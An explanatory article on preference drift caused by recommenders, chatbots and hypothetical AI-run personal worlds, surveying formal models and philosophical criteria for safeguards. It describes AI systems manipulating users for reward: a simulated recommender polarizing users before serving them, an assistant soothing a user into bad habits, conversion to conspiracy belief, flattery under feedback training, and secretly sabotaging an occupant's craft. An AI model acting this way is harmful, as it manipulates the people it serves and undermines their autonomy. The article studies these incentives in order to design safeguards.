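# Safeguards against preference drift caused by adaptive AI systems

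## How adaptive systems can change what people want

An adaptive system changes what it shows or does for a person in response to that person's behaviour or feedback. Examples include video feeds, shopping sites and chatbots that remember earlier conversations. Such a system influences the same person it learns from, so it can change the tastes it adapts to. Induced preference drift is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system, whether or not anyone optimized the system to cause it. Researchers have proposed safeguards such as penalizing predicted changes in preferences and limiting how far ahead the system plans. Much of this work comes from the study of recommenders, which are adaptive systems that choose which items a person sees, such as posts or videos.

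Star ratings are a well-studied example. A film service predicts that a customer will give a film four stars and shows the prediction beside the title. After she watches and rates the film, the service treats her rating as a fact about her taste. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction before people gave their own ratings. Shifting the prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, TV shows, songs and jokes, even when people rated a show they had just finished watching. The service then learns from the shifted ratings. If it predicts four stars for a film that the customer would otherwise have given three, she gives it about 3.35, and the prediction appears to be off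 by about 0.65 stars instead of one.

People might change their rating of a film without liking it any more or less, but a change in what they will pay is harder to explain that way. When participants named their own price for songs, raising the displayed predicted rating by one star raised what they would pay by almost 20 per cent, even though they had listened to samples first. Most of these experiments measured the effect immediately, so they do not show whether it lasts. Plain lists of recommended items, without predicted ratings, produced no detectable shift in later judgments. The displayed number therefore seems to cause the shift, and a service could avoid this distortion by leaving it out, although other kinds of drift do not depend on it.

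### How a recommender learns

Recommender systems infer people's tastes from stated preferences, such as star ratings, and far more often from behavior, such as views, clicks and purchases. Behavior is weak evidence of taste because people often choose things they turn out to dislike. Adomavicius and colleagues point to the many one-star reviews that confirmed buyers leave on Amazon.

Many systems turn this evidence into predictions by storing each person's taste as a list of numbers and each item as a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a viewer has 0.9 for comedy and −0.2 for sport. A comic boxing film with 0.5 for comedy and 1 for sport scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. In practice nobody labels the entries. The system adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the recorded behaviour of many users, so one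 person's record helps predict the reactions of others with similar records. Engineers call this collaborative filtering.

The record contains reactions only to what people came across, which the recommender strongly influenced. If a viewer never clicks on documentaries, she may dislike them, or the system may never have shown her one.

### Serving the best item now, or the most reward later

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The simplest policy shows the item predicted to get the strongest reaction at that moment. An objective that counts only the present step is called myopic. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward over time, also takes later steps into account.

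Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out how recommendation fits this mould. The state is a record of recent recommendations and how the user responded. The action is the next item or bundle of items. The reward is a number that usually comes from engagement, such as a click or a like. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The system learns a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

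r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, the system is myopic, meaning it optimizes only the immediate reward. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead still counts about 35% as much as a click now.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to optimize for longer-term results. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way of moving existing recommenders to reinforcement learning, notes that standard training gives good short-term results but can fill a feed with repetitive and narrow content. The move is costly and risky, yet large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to make it. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026), a recommender trained on the discounted reward of a whole session beat conventionally trained ones on every estimate of that reward the researchers made from logged data. A session is one continuous stretch of use, so a system with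 this objective gains from changing the user only if the change increases its reward before the session ends. Mathematically, a designer could also choose a horizon of years.

The sum also has no term for changes in the user's tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

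### Three routes to changed wants

Some preferences are easier for an adaptive system to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably than people with mild ones. A system that plans ahead can therefore earn more reward by moving the user towards an easier preference and then serving it.

In a small simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender learned to shift users' preferences in ways that earned it more clicks. Each simulated user received 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. The researchers built in one rule for how preferences changed: posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click posts from their own, up to a ceiling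 of 75 per cent. They then trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the recommender used most of the first quarter of the posts to identify their political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked but which polarized them. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click. It used a similar strategy on all of the five simulated users except the centrist.

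By a rough calculation, the detour gets more clicks over 30 posts. Thirty left-wing posts would get about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts are enough to bring her to the ceiling. Those eight would get 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would get 22 × 0.75 = 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic recommender never takes the detour because it compares only 0.4 with 0.1 at every step.

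The simulation's weakness is that the polarizing response was built into its users, in a form the paper calls greatly simplified. It shows that a learner will find such a way to change users' preferences where one exists, but it doesn't show how often real people respond this way.

The same logic applies to an assistant. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. Its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health scores better than continually encouraging good habits. So the assistant soothes her, and she returns to fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start. Neither example requires a designer who meant harm. The underlying fault is called an influence incentive. An objective has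 one when every optimal policy changes the person's preferences relative to a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed under some stated alternative to the system.

Drift can also come from exposure alone, with no gain to the system. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they meet often, which they call the mere-exposure effect. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn it into a simple rule in which each item moves the person's taste a fixed fraction k of the way towards that item:

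new taste = old taste + k × (item − old taste)

If a recommender keeps showing sport to someone who dislikes it, and each exposure closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between her taste and the sport, ten exposures close about 65 per cent of the original gap. In one experiment with pictures of made-up products, each extra viewing raised people's ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

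Repetition does not always make people like something more. People may turn against content that disappoints them, and pleasure fades. In another experiment from the same review, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their equations fit the behaviour of real users, so the rule is best read as an illustration of how small influences add up.

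Side-effect drift is change in what people want that a system causes without gaining anything from it under its objective. A myopic recommender can cause a lot of it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a loop in which popular items get more recommendations, become more popular as a result, and are liked more by the people who keep seeing them. Users become more alike and easier to predict, which benefits the system's owner even if no step in the training selected a policy for having this effect.

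Lastly, the person might have changed anyway. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. People of every age believed they had changed a lot over the past decade and expected to change relatively little over the next. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their former selves and lacked data on actual change. The objection weakens the claim that people misjudge their futures, but few people doubt that tastes change between 20 and 50 even without a recommender. Such change is not induced drift, but it looks the same in a log of clicks, so any claim of induced drift needs a baseline for how much people would have changed anyway.

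### When drift is welcome

A safeguard that prevented all changes in preferences would also do harm. A music course has failed if its students still want to hear exactly what they wanted on the first day, and much of therapy is helping people stop wanting things that hurt them. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper models preferences as reward functions that an AI system can alter. In one of its examples, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot's training rewards what Charlie approved of at the outset, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

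The result is lock-in, in which the system keeps a person's present preferences from changing even when the person would have had good reason to change them. An ordinary version can occur in any feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention a user who becomes interested in politics on his own, while a recommender relying on an old model of his tastes keeps showing him almost no political content. Safeguards therefore need a narrower aim than keeping people as they are, and someone must decide which changes count as harm.

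### From feeds to personal worlds

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a system that would supply a person's whole world, whereas a feed is a small part of most people's lives. Yampolskiy started from a different problem, how to align a very powerful AI with everyone's values at once. He split it into learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thought merging was close to impossible because people want incompatible things, so he proposed skipping it and giving each person an individual simulated universe, run by a superintelligent AI that keeps adjusting it to that person's values. A person who wanted danger, rivalry or hard problems would get them.

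The proposal depends on two large assumptions. Yampolskiy simply assumes that some present or future method will learn a person's values accurately. He also assumes a well-aligned AI that will not "directly hack the agent to game the feedback score", and so assumes that the worst form of induced drift does not occur. The first assumption helps less than it seems to, because even a perfect reading captures someone's values at only one moment, and a universe built on that reading starts to change them. Yampolskiy recognizes part of this difficulty. He calls measures of satisfaction hard to design and easy to abuse, and suggests collecting feedback both inside and outside the simulation, for example while the person watches a recording of her life in it.

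A personal world, in a broader sense than his, is a virtual environment that AI builds and continually adjusts for one person, the occupant. It supplies most or all of the occupant's experience and need not involve superintelligence. No one lives in such a world yet, and what we know about preference drift comes from feeds, chatbots and simulations. Personal worlds differ from these in five ways that make it risky to apply the findings unchanged.

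When people close a feed, they go back to things no recommender chose, such as colleagues, weather, noisy neighbours and books a friend left behind. These can shift their tastes back after the feed has changed them. In a personal world, the adaptive system would choose nearly all of these influences. It would also control conditions that feeds don't, such as how often a person's efforts succeed.

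Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could study a feed's influence in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X also offered a chronological feed, to which they randomly assigned some users for seven weeks. If an AI system adapted a whole world to one person, there would be no such alternative, and nobody else would live in an unadapted version of that world to compare her with. Her own past would be a poor substitute because she would have changed with age anyway.

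Suppose again that the occupant's tastes follow the mere-exposure rule, but so weakly that each day closes only 0.2 per cent of the gap between what she likes and what she sees. After seven weeks the gap has shrunk by about 9 per cent, a change that researchers running a modest trial could easily miss. After a year it has shrunk by half, and after ten years it has almost disappeared. Real tastes will not follow the rule so neatly, but a system can pass a short trial and still have very large effects over a lifetime.

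The people the occupant trusts may be part of the system. Yampolskiy allows for universes in which all the other beings are non-playing characters, not real people. Current chatbots already compete a little with friends. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot that consistently affirmed their views were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that after 28 days of daily chats with an AI, the share of participants who would choose a human for personal matters had fallen from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. These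 shifts are small, but the participants still had real friends who could disagree with them. In a personal world, the same objective that changed the occupant could also determine what her friends say, including when one tells her that she seems happier.

Finally, users may find it hard to leave a simulation. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for them to "forget" that they are in one, so that they do not come to feel that nothing around them is real, but users who have forgotten the outside world cannot ask to return to it. He also proposes an "undo button" for experiences that a user regrets, but a user whose preferences have changed may no longer regret the experience. Even users who know how to leave may not regain their earlier preferences by doing so. On X, turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in attitudes that came from turning it on, partly because users kept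 following the accounts it had led them to.

### An invented occupant

Ruth, a hypothetical person, lives in a personal world. She divides a ten-hour day into four hours of a demanding craft (cabinetmaking), three hours with other people and three hours of easy entertainment. Each evening she reports how satisfied she is, and the system's reward is that report. The system controls how often a cabinet joint splits, how quickly a friend answers and how good the next programme is, but it doesn't give her orders.

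When Ruth makes cabinets, her reports are high if a piece comes together and low if a week's work fails, while entertainment earns a steady, fairly good score. The system would gain little by closing the workshop while she still cares about cabinetmaking, because she would miss it and say so. If she stopped caring, she would no longer complain.

Suppose that two years later Ruth wants two hours of craft, two of company and six of entertainment, and that her evening reports have risen. This could have happened in three ways, and her reports would be the same in each case. The system may have learned to make the workshop a little more frustrating each month because her reports eventually improved when it did. Or it may have become better at choosing programmes, which raised her reports, while repetition made her fonder of watching without raising them further. Or she may have tired of fine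 joinery, as she would have done anyway, and the system adapted to the change. Ashton and Franklin say that with adaptive systems in general, it becomes impossible to know whether the system is doing a very good job or has changed its users so that it appears to.

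## Deciding which preference changes a safeguard should prevent

Ruth now spends two hours a day on cabinetmaking instead of four. To decide whether a safeguard should have prevented the change, a designer needs a baseline. Suppose Ruth would have cut back to three hours anyway if the system had never adjusted the workshop, but would have kept to four outside any personal world, with customers waiting for their tables. The system reduced her cabinetmaking by one hour a day relative to the first baseline and by two relative to the second.

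The designer also has to decide whether a user's earlier or current judgement counts. Two years ago, Ruth would have hated the idea of spending six hours a day on entertainment, but she is now content with it. Any objective the designer gives the system favours one of these judgements over the other, even if unintentionally.

### A model of changing wants

The standard model in reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, has states, actions, a transition function and one fixed reward function. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend it to people whose wants change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts, (S, Θ, A, T, R):

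- S is the set of states s that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions a open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
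- R(θ, x) is the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would give to a step x, where a step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows.

The state θ can differ from the one the person is actually in. For example, a man who has never believed in a conspiracy theory can still have a firm view about what an AI system should show him if he came to believe one.

Engineers who treat the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, and keep a single reward function that depends on it, still have to decide which cognitive state to use when evaluating a step that changes it. Once they have chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, they can always turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the history in the state and giving the score as a reward at the end. This conversion works equally well with any rule, so engineers can't use it to choose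 one.

The model's baseline is the natural reward evolution. This is the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … when the system follows an inaction policy, which means that it does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

For a feed, inaction could mean showing posts chronologically or at random. A personal world has no obvious equivalent, because cabinet joints have to split at some rate and friends have to answer at some speed. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where defining it is hardest, which implies a great deal of caution for personal worlds.

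A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximizes the expected total of R(θ, x) over the whole period, with θ held fixed even when the person is in another state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In a hypothetical case, Bob starts out not believing in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which makes or keeps him a non-believer. As a non-believer, Bob rates a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy content. As a believer, he rates a step −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows him the content. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by Bob's preferences as a non-believer is never to show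 the content, while the best policy by his preferences as a believer is always to show it.

Suppose the system scores each step by the value Bob gives it at the time. Bob is still a non-believer when he sees the first conspiracy, so that step scores -100. He is a believer by the second, which scores 100 and brings the total to 0, and the third brings it to 100. Doing nothing would have given totals of 10, 20 and 30 after the same steps. A system that plans two steps ahead therefore leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him and keeps showing him conspiracies. At the start, Bob would have refused to be shown conspiracies, even for the times when he would be a believer.

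Most readers will side with the non-believer, but the numbers don't explain why. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge −100 while tired and 100 once she has energy. Many people would approve of this nudge. But because the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula applied to these numbers can both allow the nudge for Diana and leave Bob alone.

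Extending the model to include whatever makes the two cases different is reasonable in principle, but in practice people would have to express that difference in their ratings. Methods that learn from ratings already mix tastes with moods and mistakes.

### The man who wanted to be a poet

Favouring the person's original wishes is not always the safe choice, although Bob's case makes it look like one. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, which is to be a poet even if poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

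An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. This turns him into someone who values each further step at −10. The assistant changes him because he can't have the life he asked for otherwise. It has no incentive to make him unhappy.

In a more mundane version from the same paper, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The only way to get him to drink two is to make him so worried about dehydration that he aims for three. The result would satisfy his original self, but his new self would be anxious and still short of its target.

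### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in who judges. In the table, xₜ is step t, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step, h is the number of steps, and Σ sums over all steps. Under each objective, the system maximizes the expected value of the sum. Bob starts as a non-believer, and the period lasts at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | What it does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
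|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, xₜ) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ R(θₕ, xₜ) | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, xₜ) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(θ, xₜ), averaged over the states θ he would probably have been in at step t under inaction | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
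| Constrained | Σ R(θₜ, xₜ), using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | R(θₜ, xₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | Σ R(p, xₜ), where p is one chosen cognitive state | Depends on p | Depends on p |
| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | No single sum: no reachable self may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

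The real-time objective rests on the idea that each moment should be judged by the person living through it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Besides converting Bob, the objective can overrule a person whose earlier and later selves agree. In one example, a person prefers to be left alone both before and after a change, but rates every outcome higher after it. The system changes her because the higher ratings give a larger total.

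Adding the numbers makes sense only if 100 from a believer and 100 from a non-believer measure the same thing. Nothing in the model would stop the non-believing Bob and the believing Bob from each choosing more extreme numbers to outweigh the other. That is a problem for anyone who defends the objective by saying that Bob would have given conversion a much lower number than −100 if it were really so bad for him.

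The final objective relies on hindsight, which is attractive because people often learn what was good for them, but it gives earlier selves no say. Even a system that takes only one step would convert Bob, because the believer he becomes rates that step 100, while the non-believer he would otherwise remain rates being left alone only 10. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can do well in these comparisons by flattering people or hiding information.

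The initial objective can still give a system a reason to influence people's preferences, even though later changes in those preferences don't affect how it scores a step. Derek's case is one example, and lock-in is another. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and try to restore his belief if he loses it. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because he is likely to give the same answers if the system has kept him in the same state.

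A system can also lock in a person's preferences by obstructing her. In a cooking video game, a player can carry onions to the pots or finished soups to the counter, and doing either job makes her like it more. She starts out caring only about serving soup and the team's score. Delivering one onion would shift her preference halfway towards delivering onions and change how she plays. A robot partner that optimizes for her initial preferences therefore does better by blocking her from ever delivering an onion, even when the onion would raise the score.

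The natural-shift objective loosens this by using the judgements the person would have reached without the system. It allows some growth, but no more than she would have managed alone, which is a poor standard for a tutor or a therapist. It still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

The constrained objective goes further and forbids the system from having any effect on how the person's wants develop. Real-time reward seems harmless within that limit, but almost every useful action affects what someone wants, so the system may end up doing nothing. The myopic objective instead makes the system ignore the future. This protects Bob, but influence that increases reward immediately, such as clickbait, can still be optimal.

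With a privileged objective, the designer picks which of a person's selves to treat as having the correct judgement. The results can be good if the choice is good, but picking the ambitious Derek still turns him into an unhappy poet. A more demanding version uses the judgement the person would reach if she knew more and thought faster, but no one can put her in that state to ask her.

### Why the most cautious objective may permit only inaction

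The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal for allowing influence without choosing a favourite self. Write V(θ, π) for the expected total that the person in state θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. The method doesn't require comparing one self's numbers with another's.

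The test works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, the system must do nothing. As a non-believer, Bob values inaction at 10h over h steps, and each conspiracy the system shows him lowers that total by 110, so a policy that shows even one fails the test. For the same reason, the system may not nudge the energetic Diana.

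Requiring a person's selves to agree does not fully protect them either. A system with this objective would still make the man who drinks too little water anxious, an outcome that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess.

A personal world would probably make the objective stricter. The test rules out anything the person would object to in any cognitive state she could reach under some policy, and a system that controls nearly everything she experiences can produce many more of these states than a feed can. In some of them, she will object to almost anything. The system may therefore do less as its power over her grows, which is sensible for a safeguard but could leave her in a world that never adapts to her.

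All these examples are small and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system has full information about every reachable self and how each one arises, so they leave out the errors a real system would make. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which tries to extend the DR-MDP approach, concludes from it that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers specify how to evaluate preference change. It also argues that influence on preferences "is neither bad nor avoidable".

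### Asking the person afterwards

Since the formulas don't determine who should judge, a designer may prefer to ask the person whether she approves of a change in her own preferences after learning how it came about. Such approval is called endorsement on reflection. Economists and lawyers have debated a similar idea about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing options. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers by listing healthy dishes first. Under the "as judged by themselves" test of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, a nudge is legitimate if people would approve of it afterwards, with full information and time to think.

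The test of whether people are better off by their own judgment works best when they knew what they wanted all along. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates nudges that help people satisfy clear existing preferences or overcome a lack of self-control from nudges that help produce people's later preferences. Preference drift induced by an AI system belongs with the second group, which is harder to judge.

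*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives an example in which asking someone afterwards whether they approve of a change plainly goes wrong. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child he is dead set against adopting. He comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he says he is happy about it, because otherwise he would never have had this child. His approval is informed and sincere, but it depends on preferences the government manipulated him into having.

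Sometimes later approval is itself a sign of trouble. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) describes adaptive preferences, which people form without intending to, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If Ruth's system makes her cabinet joints split more often until she loses interest in the craft, her preferences have changed in the same way, except that the system created the obstacle. Her indifference is then no evidence that giving up the craft was good for her.

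Requiring approval both before and after the change would block the government's campaign, because the man who didn't want to adopt would have refused beforehand. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tests this requirement with another prospective parent. Before adopting, she values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If she adopts, she will value them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adopting meets the requirement. Yet it leaves her with a life she values at 12, when she would otherwise have had one she valued at 120.

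Asking which preferences she would like to have doesn't help much either. Pettigrew points out that people's views about their own preferences often change along with those preferences. A parent, for example, usually wants to be someone who puts their child first.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has a deeper objection to asking beforehand. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way, or that revise their core preferences (both definitions are quoted in Friedman's 2015 *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Falling in love for the first time can do both. Before such an experience, a person doesn't know what she would be approving. In Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, part of the answer is that an authentic life includes discovering what it is like to live with one's choices,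 even those that bring hardship. That gives people much more reason to choose a transformation for themselves than it gives a system to choose one for them.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that people's own judgement is indeterminate for such life-changing choices, because they might be happy either way. Moving into a personal world would very likely be such a choice. A contented occupant's approval of her world shows little if she would have been just as contented outside it.

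### Weighing earlier and later selves

If neither the earlier nor the later self can decide alone, perhaps both should have a say. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) complicates this by treating a person's identity over time as a matter of connections, such as memories and intentions, that can be stronger or weaker. On that view, pleasing Ruth at 70 does not straightforwardly compensate Ruth at 30, any more than pleasing a stranger would.

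Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time. As Carroll and colleagues summarize him, every evaluation is made from the point of view of a particular moment. They match their initial objective with his "present-aim theory", the view that people should act on their current aims, without giving special weight to future ones.

Pettigrew is more hopeful. He treats a person as a group of selves, and has the present self decide on behalf of the group by taking a weighted average of what they all value. For the parent who would end up miserable, Pettigrew gives three quarters of the weight to the present self and one quarter to the future one:

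Adopting: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

Remaining child-free: 120

The weights now correctly rule out the nudge. But in a companion case, a man values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, and would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, adoption scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 against 12, so the government could legitimately nudge him towards it, a result Pettigrew accepts.

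The exact weights matter less here than the size of the future self's numbers, which an adaptive system may be able to change. Adoption wins for the reluctant man unless his present self has at least about 97 per cent of the weight, and it loses for the parent who would be miserable unless her present self has at least about 93 per cent. But if a system could make the reluctant man value his new life at 1,000, adoption would win even with 99 per cent of the weight on his present self (0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 17.92). A system that runs a whole world might be able to produce devotion on that scale, though a government can't. A designer who uses a weighted average would therefore need to cap how much any later self's enthusiasm can count.

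Pettigrew does recognize limits on the weights. Every self should have some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and a past self who made sacrifices may deserve more. He also notes, in discussing pensions, that people often haven't settled how much they care about their future selves. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person sets the weights afresh at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans, which is a serious practical defect for a system that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

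### Judging how the change came about

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they can't yet fully appreciate. A student who takes a music course may find the music dull but suspect that it has something worth hearing. She takes the course because she partly grasps the music's value and hopes to understand it better. Callard considers this a rational way to acquire values, even though the student's present tastes don't support it.

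Ammann (2023) argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens. A man who goes to jazz concerts until he learns to love jazz has changed legitimately, while a woman whom a cult has conditioned to love it has not. The difference is how much each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept playing it is an intermediate case.

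Such a rule appeals to designers mainly because it doesn't require them to rank ways to live. An engineer can forbid the system from secretly making Ruth's workshop more frustrating without deciding whether cabinetmaking is better than television. The rule would have prevented one of the three ways her day might have changed, and left her free to tire of cabinetmaking on her own.

However, being able to stop doesn't remove the need to judge results. It would protect Derek, who dislikes his new life and would quit, but would do little for Bob, who no longer wants to leave. An exit protects people against changes that make them unhappy, while designers worry most about drift that leaves people content.

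The rule also cannot prohibit every change that a person did not direct. People who learn that they are seriously ill often revise their values, and many are glad of it. Deciding which undirected changes are acceptable involves judging what was worth gaining. Even calling an influence manipulative requires a standard of good reasoning, which people disagree about. For example, whether it is legitimate to nudge someone into saving more for retirement depends partly on whether caring little about old age is irrational.

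Gentle repetition raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ruth's system never deceives her, never stops her from leaving, and shows her good programmes every evening until she prefers them to her workshop. No single evening breaks a rule about process. To decide how much repetition is too much, a designer has to consider how far her tastes have moved and whether losing her craft matters. Rules about process are still worth having because they catch the clearest abuses and need the least agreement about values, but slow and pleasant kinds of drift need other rules.

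### What a designer must write down

No objective or philosophical account removes the need for these decisions. They should be on paper before the system starts to adapt, while its effects on the occupant can't yet influence the answers. For Ruth's world, the document would have to specify:

- What her preferences are compared with, such as the course they would take if the workshop ran at fixed settings, or the course they would take outside.
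- Which changes count. Losing interest in a craft should, while being too tired for it on a Tuesday should not. Changes of belief need a decision of their own, since Ruth may stop wanting something because she has learned a fact about it or because the system has misled her.
- Which of her selves judge, at what dates and with what weights. This includes how much force to give to wishes she recorded before she entered, as patients do in an advance directive.
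- Which means the system may never use, even if every version of Ruth would approve of the outcome. Secretly changing how often her work fails is an obvious candidate.
- Which outcomes need review by someone outside however gently they came about, for example if she no longer cares about any other person or no longer wants to be able to leave.
- What the system does when her selves disagree. If the answer is "nothing", the document has to say how often joints split and how quickly friends answer while the system is doing nothing.

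## Measuring how much a system has changed its users

Once a designer has specified which changes in Ruth's preferences count, someone has to check whether they are happening. Clicks, views and purchases aren't enough to show this, because they depend on what the system offered as well as what people want.

Suppose a news site shows a reader 100 stories in one month, 20 of them about sport. She opens half of the sport stories and a quarter of the rest, which makes 10 sport stories and 20 others, so sport is a third of her reading. The next month the site shows her 60 sport stories and 40 others. She opens 30 and 10, so sport is now three quarters of her reading, although her tastes have not changed.

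Dividing clicks by the number of stories shown solves this case, because she opens half the sport stories in both months. But it fails when the recommender improves. If the site learns to show her football, which she likes, instead of golf, which she ignores, her click rate on sport rises even though her preferences haven't changed.

The division also requires a record of everything she saw, and real logs have gaps. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, only 11,440 of 17,232 clicks, about two thirds, had a recommendation list from the same day. The audit also had only each user's current list of interests, so it could compare those interests with what the user read but could not show whether they had changed. Viewing records have the same weakness. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that anyone who estimates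 tastes from choices has to account for how recommendations influenced those choices.

### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

Researchers can't observe the same person both with the system and under the baseline, so they have to estimate how her preferences would have developed under the baseline.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to different algorithms | The average difference between the algorithms' effects on people | Drift that both algorithms cause equally, and opposite shifts that cancel out |
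| Switching an algorithm on or off | The effect of starting or stopping a platform's real algorithm | When switching off, any earlier change that lasts |
| Bots that replay a user's history | What a recommender offers, compared with what the user went on to watch | Any change in a person |
| Repeated questions about fixed scenarios | Changes in stated preferences while the options stay the same | The cause of the change, unless there is a comparison group |

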